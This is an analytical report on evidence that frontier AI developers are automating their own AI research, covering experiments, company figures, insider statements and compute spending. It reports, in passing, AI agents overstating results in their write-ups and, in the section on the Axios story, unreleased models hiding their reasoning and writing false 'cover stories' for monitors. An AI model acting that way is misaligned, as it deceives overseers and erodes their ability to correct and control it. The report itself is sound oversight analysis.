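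AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works in a similar way but improves other programs instead of itself. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The method works only when a computer can score the result, such as the speed of a calculation or the size of a mathematical construction.

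AlphaEvolve improved some programs that help to run or train AI. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training, although people chose the calculation and tested the result before using it.

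A 1% reduction is small. A company would need 69 successive reductions of that size to halve the training time, and gains may get harder to find once AlphaEvolve has improved the most wasteful programs. But even 0.7% is worth a lot to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so Google had a strong reason to use the results long before it published anything about them.

When Google announced AlphaEvolve, the new scheduling rule had been running in its data centres for more than a year. The longest delay between any of the five known models and its confirmation was shorter, at about ten months. Outsiders' one useful hint was FunSearch, an earlier system that Google DeepMind published in December 2023, which also combined a language model with automatic tests to discover programs. A careful reader in 2024 could have guessed that Google was trying something similar on its own software,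 but could not have known whether it was working.

This is probably the best documented case of a frontier developer quietly using AI to improve the systems that produce AI. It shows that a developer can make modest gains of this kind while publishing nothing about them for a year. A much larger gain might be harder to hide, because it would affect how often the company released models or how much it charged for them.

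### AI research with a fixed score

Agents do best when someone else has chosen the problem and written a reliable test. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with each other.

Anthropic measured progress between two reference points. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

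(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the experiment, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, those shares would mean reaching 64.6% and 79.4%.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours. The comparison therefore shows what a company can get by running many agents at once, rather than how good one agent is compared with one person. This still matters because a developer can start a hundred more agents much faster than it can hire a hundred more researchers.

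The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas against one score will tend to find some that work on that test but may help little elsewhere. People chose the question and designed the scoring, so the experiment did not test whether agents could do either.

Anthropic runs a narrower test each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still gives correct results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast. That code presumably left plenty of room for improvement, so a similar speedup is unlikely for a real training run that experts have already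 optimised.

### AI research without a known route

Inventing a method is harder than tuning one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to match a recent human discovery. The researchers picked a paper the models had never seen, about a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave the agents the same kind of problem and measured how much of the human method's gain the agents achieved.

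OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on their experiments, and their write-ups overstated the results. A company that relied on its agents' reports could therefore overestimate how much of its research it had automated.

This is the best public evidence that current models cannot yet replace AI researchers, but it covers only one problem. A published method is also a demanding standard, because it is one of the ideas that worked, and many human researchers try for months without finding anything as good. The comparison would be fairer if several human teams had attempted the same problem with the same budget.

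Tests like this also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI tried two newer models whose training data already included the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, and their results can't show whether they would have invented the method. To test new models, researchers need a steady supply of discoveries too recent to be in the training data. A developer has such a supply in its own unpublished research. It could give an internal model a problem its staff worked on last month and compare the model's answer with theirs, and outsiders might never hear about the result.

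Anthropic has found some progress on research judgement. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%. Anthropic notes that the comparison is uneven because it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The improvement over five months is therefore more informative than either percentage. However, the test covers only choosing the next step in an investigation, which is much easier than deciding which investigation is worth starting.

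### Which parts of the loop are public

Public experiments cover some parts of recursive self-improvement much better than others.

| Part of the work | Best public result | What nobody has shown in these tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving an agent's own tools | The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on a coding benchmark | Gains that continue long after the obvious fixes |
| Making training more efficient | AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Large savings that AI systems found without people choosing the target |
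| Running experiments towards a fixed score | Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of a performance gap | Reliable transfer to production models |
| Inventing a training method | 15% of the gain from a human method | A new method as good as the human one |
| Choosing questions and judging results | Better suggestions for the next step in a session | A research programme that experts accept |
| Training a successor | No full-scale test | A new frontier model that AI built without human direction |

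The gaps in the last column have different causes. Agents failed to match the human training method after a serious attempt, which is evidence that the public models of October 2026 weren't good enough. But nobody outside the companies could have tested whether an AI system can train a frontier model, because that needs a frontier developer's computing power. The lack of a public demonstration is therefore not evidence that no company has managed it internally.

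OpenRSI, an early-stage project with partners at several universities, plans to fill some of these gaps by testing whether agents can improve on the methods people used in open model-development projects. Each run of one sample task needs 18,432 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $37,000, roughly twice the computing cost of Anthropic's whole automated-researcher experiment. The largest model in that task has about 2.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and an agent would probably need many runs to find an improvement.

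The public minimum will probably also rise. In METR's November 2026 review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models' AI research abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If a developer's internal models are several months ahead, they may already be able to do some tasks that public models fail today. Epoch AI's result makes it unlikely that a company could have handed all of its research to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is much weaker evidence about an unreleased model, especially one trained specifically to do AI research.

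## What companies' own figures say about AI doing their research

Only a developer can count how much of its own research AI already does, although outsiders can test how well a public model does AI research. Three developers published such counts in 2026. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* has data up to May, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 6 September, and Google DeepMind's findings appeared in October in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). At all three companies, AI does much of the coding and people remain closely involved. Toner and colleagues note that some observers take this kind of evidence as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

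### Who writes the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably slightly too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and automatic tools produced some of the lines not credited to Claude.

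The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Code output has also risen outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits, or saved code changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Most of the people making those commits weren't building frontier models, so the eightfold increase at Anthropic is weak evidence of faster AI research.

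The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence of how independently it works. AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code too, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). If an engineer tells an agent what to change, corrects it twice and accepts the result, the AI has written all of the code under a person's direction. Anthropic's 80% figure doesn't measure how much its engineers steered the changes.

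Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers must check the model's code line by line because it too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic's own account is more favourable. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. The company acknowledges that human review has become a new bottleneck.

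### Agent hours and spending

By OpenAI's own measurement, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over agents running in parallel and the subagents they start. The figure counts running time, so it doesn't mean that agents did three days' worth of research for each day a person worked.

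The figure measures effort, and more effort isn't always better. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing a serious bug. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall even though research was faster.

The spending figures have similar problems. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices customers pay, not OpenAI's own costs. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Divided across the whole organisation, the top tenth's spending alone comes to more than $700 a day per person, which is more than the median researcher's total. A few heavy users therefore pull up the average, and the typical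 researcher probably runs much less agent time than the 3.1 figure suggests.

The median stayed at around $150 into July and then rose about fourfold by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for about a month before the public did, and some of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work. An outsider who saw this figure every week might be able to tell when a company had started using a new model, but OpenAI published the chart only after it had released Astra.

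### What the agents do

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

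That last finding is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI counted tokens. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents were choosing half of OpenAI's projects, planning could still be a tiny share of their output. The better evidence is OpenAI's direct statement that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

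Some of OpenAI's less prominent figures are harder to inflate. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. People presumably stop asking colleagues when agents give them good enough answers. Researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power has also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

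Both companies used AI to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. Anthropic's success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. It counted a session as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. OpenAI's success rates also generally rose between January and July, but they aren't comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI counted tasks as successes even if a person had stepped in. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both companies' rates also depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over, and staff may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do.

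These results help in judging OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern" by its deadline of September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal and judged whether it had met it. The claim is plausible, mainly because the definition is modest. People still have to find a problem and define it well, and an agent can qualify even if someone corrects it several times.

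Anthropic has more direct evidence on judgement from its comparison of next steps. At moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, a Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results allow a rough calculation. If a share *q* of a researcher's choices are poor and the rest are strong, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in

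0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of cases. This reaches one half only when *q* is about 68%. A researcher would have to choose badly at two steps out of three before handing every decision to the model became an improvement. Real research also includes many ordinary moments that neither set covers, so the threshold is approximate. But the control result, which Anthropic reports in a footnote, suggests that Claude was still much more useful in spring 2026 as a second opinion than as a replacement.

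### How well staff can judge their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

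People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower.

Those developers needed about 71 minutes with AI for a task that takes an hour without it, and believed they had needed 48. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by the same factor would give about 2.7, but there is no good reason to expect the same error at a different company with far better tools. The slowdown is out of date, since the developers used AI from early 2025. The more lasting finding is that skilled people who had just finished the work couldn't tell whether AI had helped or hindered them.

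Anthropic's respondents had a harder question because they had to imagine working without any AI. One employee Anthropic quotes had not personally written any code for about five months. Such an employee may remember coding without AI as slower than it was, or may have lost some of the skill.

Estimates of time saved on single projects have a different weakness, which is that they can count work nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If so, Claude didn't save the company four years, but did something useful that the company had not thought worth four years of a person's time.

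### Why faster tasks don't make research equally fast

By Amdahl's law, if half the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes only about 1.8 times faster:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.82

A project that took 100 days now takes 55, because AI does half of the work in 5 days instead of 50. People still spend 50 days on the other half, which is now about nine-tenths of the schedule. If the AI's part were 100 times faster than it originally was, instead of 10 times, the project would be only another four and a half days shorter. Finding more work that AI can do would save much more time.

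| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI's part 10 times faster | AI's part 50 times faster | AI's part takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

For Anthropic's staff to produce four times as much, AI would have to speed up at least three-quarters of their work, because the rest would have to fit into a quarter of the time all the work used to take. That is possible for someone who mostly writes code, but harder to believe of the company's research as a whole, which includes waiting for experiments to finish.

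OpenAI likewise says of its own figures that, as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit. Agents can write the code for twice as many experiments, but the company still needs chips to run them, and the agents use chips that could have run experiments.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same order. If writing code takes almost no effort, a researcher might test ten rough ideas at once instead of taking a week to choose the best one, and so need less of the judgement that AI can't yet supply. Anthropic relies on a similar argument when it says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from rare flashes of insight. But the company also reports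 that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, so choosing among them has become a bottleneck too.

The best measure of results in Anthropic's essay is probably the code-speed test, because the task and scoring are the same for every model. The rise from about 3 times to about 52 times is good evidence that models improved quickly at one kind of task. The effect on Anthropic's research as a whole depends on how much of it consists of such tasks, which the company hasn't said.

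### Google's two answers

All three companies have published a conclusion about the overall pace of their research. Anthropic writes that AI already makes the company move much faster than before, and OpenAI writes that its figures fit many staff members' impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

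On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems. This meaning is much looser than AI improving itself without human direction, and the October report had already acknowledged some automation of this sort.

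The two statements can both be true. Suppose a lab's index used to rise by 10 points a year, but the easy ideas are running out, so the same staff would now add only 7 without AI. If AI adds the other 3, it is a major factor in the year's progress, yet the index rises as fast as before. A steady trend therefore doesn't show that AI contributes little. Kavukcuoglu might also have been describing work done after the report's data ended, or speaking loosely in an interview. He gave no figure, at least in this account, so the October report deserves more weight.

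Measures of capability also come late. METR (2026) distinguishes AI's contribution to the inputs of research from a change in the output, and points out that nobody can see a change in output until a model is finished. If agents began to speed up a company's research in August, the evidence might not appear in its models for months. To credit AI with any acceleration, a company must estimate how much came from human researchers and from additional computing power. METR cites the system card for Claude Mythos Preview as an example of an attempt to do this.

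The October report is good evidence that AI had not greatly accelerated the research behind Google's models up to Argon. Because of this delay, it is much weaker evidence about what Google's agents were doing that autumn.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry's enormous spending, according to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. If investors are paying for self-improvement, a lab that reports none will have to explain why.

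Customers are another audience for these figures. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products. The figure is good advertising, since a business that copied OpenAI's researchers would buy a lot of agent time. METR also notes a more general bias, that companies tend to report successes rather than failures.

Companies have the strongest reasons to play down automation in safety documents. A finding of rapid acceleration could trigger stricter precautions under a company's own safety framework, which would cause delays and cost money. Google's finding appeared in a safety document. A company might also prefer that competitors not know how well its agents work.

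Anthropic and OpenAI also have a policy interest. Anthropic's essay argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI wants a rule requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Evidence of fast automation supports both proposals. The companies may be sincere, but readers can't treat their warnings as reluctant admissions.

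The most believable details are therefore those that weaken a document's main message, such as Anthropic's 20% control result, the interventions in OpenAI's longer tasks, and Google's acknowledgement that AI is automating parts of its research. These suggest that by mid-2026 AI carried out much of the research at the three companies, while people still mostly directed it. None of the companies was probably hiding a fully automated loop, since a company with one would hardly need thousands of dollars of agent time per researcher and a person to correct the agents. However, the averages might not reveal a small, separate project.

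### What all three leave out

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much AI automates research in practice. It proposes metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects, including whether it speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. The companies' disclosures go beyond benchmarks but mostly cover the extent of automation rather than its effects.

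The most important omission is again the gain in efficiency. None of the three companies has published figures over time showing how long it takes to halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If that time fell from twelve months to six after a company introduced agents, it would be strong evidence of faster research, whether people or agents wrote the code.

The disclosures also leave out results from models that were still secret. Anthropic's staff answered the March survey about Mythos Preview before the company announced the model, and the public saw the answers only later. OpenAI's post came out two days before the company confirmed the existence of its new mathematics model, and doesn't mention it. Companies evidently collect figures on their internal models while these are still secret. The figures they publish describe the previous stage of their research, and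 a few months can now make a large difference.

Finally, the companies don't show how they divide computing power by purpose, such as between experiments designed by people and those designed by agents. If a company gave a growing share to agents' experiments, that would suggest it trusted their judgement enough to commit computing power to it. OpenAI came closest to publishing this, almost by accident, when it described the effects of new security restrictions on Astra in August. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

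OpenAI didn't directly publish the share of chips that Astra-class models had before the change, but it can be estimated from those three percentages. If the Astra-class models had *A* chips and the others had *B*, then 0.172*B* is about 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* is nearly three times *A*. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Earlier restrictions had already reduced Astra's allocation by then, so its normal share may have been larger. The calculation can't show how much of the computing went to experiments that agents had proposed.

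## What researchers and employees say is being kept back

Staff at AI companies know about models that the published figures don't yet cover, and some have talked to researchers and journalists or signed public statements. They have mostly said what they expect or fear, and very little about particular unreleased systems.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

The most detailed account is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and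 recommendations.

The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, which milestones would signal a sharp acceleration, what companies would do with systems that could cause one, and how serious the risks were. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify all the other risks.

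The team had invited 182 people, however, and those who worry about the subject were probably more likely to accept. If only half of the 182 were worried, but worried people were four times as likely to take part, 20 of the 25 participants would still be worried. The result is good evidence that well-informed researchers hold this view, but poor evidence of how common it is.

The abstract's other main figure, that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments, is harder to accept. In the body of the paper, of the 20 who answered, only ten clearly expected this and another six gave mixed answers. Even counting all six, the total would be 16. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so ten out of 20 is the safer figure. The team used Claude to sort the answers into these categories and did not measure how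 often a second human reader would have agreed with the first author's coding.

The interviewers asked participants to suppose that such systems existed, not what their employers already had, so a company researcher could answer fully without giving away a secret. The interviews are mainly useful as evidence about incentives. In 12 of them, participants argued that releasing the model would help competitors, and in 10, they argued that companies would prefer to spend scarce computing power on their own research. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million.

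A PhD student expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. Participants in seven interviews thought governments might stop companies from keeping such systems to themselves. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) points out that the US government has since done the opposite at least once, by temporarily suspending access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

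### Why company researchers and academics disagreed

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. All the participants at frontier developers said they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their superiors encouraged it. One participant said that raising it in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

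Participants offered several explanations for this divide, which Field groups under selection (people who believe in the technology choose to work at these companies), proximity (staff there have watched progress beat expectations) and hype (companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors). Only proximity gives outsiders a reason to defer to company researchers.

The four former employees provide a small test of whether proximity is the main explanation, because they had some of the same experience but no longer worked under the same incentives. Their views were mixed on how clear the path was, which counts slightly against that explanation. However, they may have left before the most striking progress, or because they already disagreed.

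### The statement on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

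The most relevant claim for outsiders is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." This is a tentative belief, given without a date or result. It added little to what the companies had already said, since Anthropic had published an essay on recursive self-improvement the month before.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed the employees' open letter, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* he calls one of its phrases "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. People who know and believe very different things can sign a letter worded this way. By one count he quotes, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

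The signers' own comments are more informative. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user, includes 70 comments. Most are about policy, but a few describe the signer's work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote code a year earlier, but now gives Claude high-level instructions while it runs the experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock.

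Mowshowitz quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI as saying that he used to wish "big training wins" were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Of these remarks, this one comes closest to hinting at unpublished results. It suggests that OpenAI was finding large improvements more easily than before, although it may have been partly a joke. It doesn't make clear whether people or agents were finding them.

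Other signers were less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

### The Axios report

The sources in Mills's November 2026 Axios story made much stronger claims. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all, according to the sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed.

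OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. Neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models exist, but both companies had already published results from unreleased models.

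Mills published no test records with the story, so readers can't tell how often a model escaped its controls, whether testers had reduced its safeguards first, or how many of the sources had seen this happen. The more than two dozen sources were "familiar with the internal debates", and some worked outside the companies. Mills mentions AI research only as one of several fields in which the models had advanced. The story is therefore decent evidence of alarm among staff, but offers very little about self-modifying or self-replicating systems.

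Other writers made the claims sound stronger. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) described the sources as more than two dozen employees who were developing the models themselves. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, also wrote of dozens of employees in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, but allowed that some of it might be PR. Both articles repeat the Axios story, so they add no independent evidence.

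An earlier disclosure by Anthropic supports the most modest of the claims. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them. An outsider who had heard a rumour of a stronger unreleased model would have been right to believe it, but might have guessed wrong about why Anthropic had not released the model.

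### How far to trust insiders

The best reason to believe insiders is that they have used the systems. Some also make claims against their own interest, which people usually find more credible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the pacing statement, made one such claim in *Import AI 467*, the issue of his newsletter that covered the statement. He described a study in which Claude agents attempted two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both of the agents' papers. Clark took this as a sign that fully automated AI development could come later than some expect.

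Claims about dangerous models are harder to classify. A company is hurt when its staff admit that they can't control a model, but it looks good when they say the model is extremely powerful. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026 and had gone public by the time of the Axios story. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI #192* that its messages to investors differed from its other rhetoric. If a source owns shares in the company, an admission that it can't control a model deserves more trust than a claim that the model is extremely powerful.

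The pacing statement is even harder to read as a reluctant admission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One signer, Google DeepMind's Jasjeet Sekhon, has also called recursive self-improvement a key part of the investment thesis for AI spending.

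A large number of sources is weaker evidence when they all work together. If 24 independent sources each doubled the odds that a claim was true, they would multiply the odds by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If all 24 had heard the claim in the same meeting, the factor would be closer to 2. Alarmed staff are also more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. In July, about 16,000 people on LinkedIn listed Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer, so two dozen sources could come from a very small minority.

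Nobody seems to have systematically tracked whether insiders' hints turn out to be true, but outsiders can check a few. The earliest is OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* revisits. Two others come from the 2025 interviews.

| What insiders indicated | What happened later | How well it held up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full GPT-2 was too dangerous to release (February 2019) | OpenAI released it nine months later, and the feared harms had not appeared | Poorly on the danger |
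| OpenAI had made an important discovery called Q* (November 2023) | OpenAI released o1 ten months later | Well on the project's existence, but too vague to judge its importance |
| AI would handle 40-hour tasks after about five more doublings of four months each, which means spring 2027 | By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt a program that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks | Well, and perhaps too cautious |
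| Companies would keep models that can speed up AI research internal (half of the clear answers) | Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | Partly |

The program-rebuilding result, which Clark also covers, comes from a test with an unusually clear goal, so it makes the third forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was. In these few cases, insiders were more accurate about whether something existed and how fast AI was improving than about what harm it would do. But four well-known examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Later accounts can also give forecasters too much credit. Field lists top results at the mathematics olympiad among the milestones that AI has passed since the interviews, but OpenAI announced its result in July 2025, before the interviews began.

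### What confidentiality keeps out

Employees of frontier developers normally sign confidentiality agreements, and they can lose their jobs or be sued for breaking one. In 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the reports.

Under such agreements, employees can usually say they are worried about the pace of progress, because that reveals no trade secret, but they can't publish test scores or training methods. Anonymous sources also have reason to be vague, since precise details can identify them. The public therefore hears a lot about how employees feel and very little about results. The Axios story would probably have lacked test records whether or not its sources had seen any, so the lack of records is only weak evidence against the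 claims.

A secret is also less likely to leak when few people know it, because the source is easier to identify. Someone who discloses an experiment known to eight people takes a much greater risk than someone who discloses a model known to 500. Leaks are therefore more likely to reveal a company-wide argument about releases than a small team's work on a self-modifying system. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps only if the person trusts that it covers their case.

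Fear of retaliation is hard to measure, but the pacing statement offers a clue. In the copy that akrolsmir saved, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or nearly 24%, withheld their names. They included staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies endorsed the statement. The anonymous signers gave no reasons, and some may have wanted only to avoid publicity. Still, if people hesitate to publicly sign a statement their employer supports, more would presumably hesitate to contradict their employer.

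Researchers can reduce this problem by guaranteeing anonymity, as Field and colleagues did. They replaced participants' names and let participants review their quotes before publication. Field suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could run ongoing anonymous interviews with company researchers, and wants Congress to question chief executives and senior researchers under oath. If CAISI asked the same questions every few months and recorded dated predictions, it would also begin building a track record, which insider hints now lack.

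## What spending, hiring and the pace of releases reveal

AI companies can tell their staff to keep quiet, but they can't easily hide how many chips they buy, how many people they employ or how often they release models. Outsiders can track these things without anyone's permission. However, a company with a secret self-improving system would leave many of the same traces as one that is just growing fast.

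### Computing power

Computing power is probably the most useful trace, because a company can't train or run large models without it. Epoch AI publishes many of the best-known estimates, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects them. The world's computing power for AI grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs, which produce the models it releases. The other 90% went to experiments, which used more computing power than serving customers did. The proportions seem to be similar at Chinese companies.

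A large experimental budget is therefore normal. OpenAI had one before its agents could do much research, so outsiders can infer little about self-improvement from the fact that a company uses most of its computing power for unpublished experiments. But they can infer how much hidden work is possible. If a tenth of research computing produces everything the public can use, a company could give much of the rest to experiments that agents design, without buying more chips or delaying its next release.

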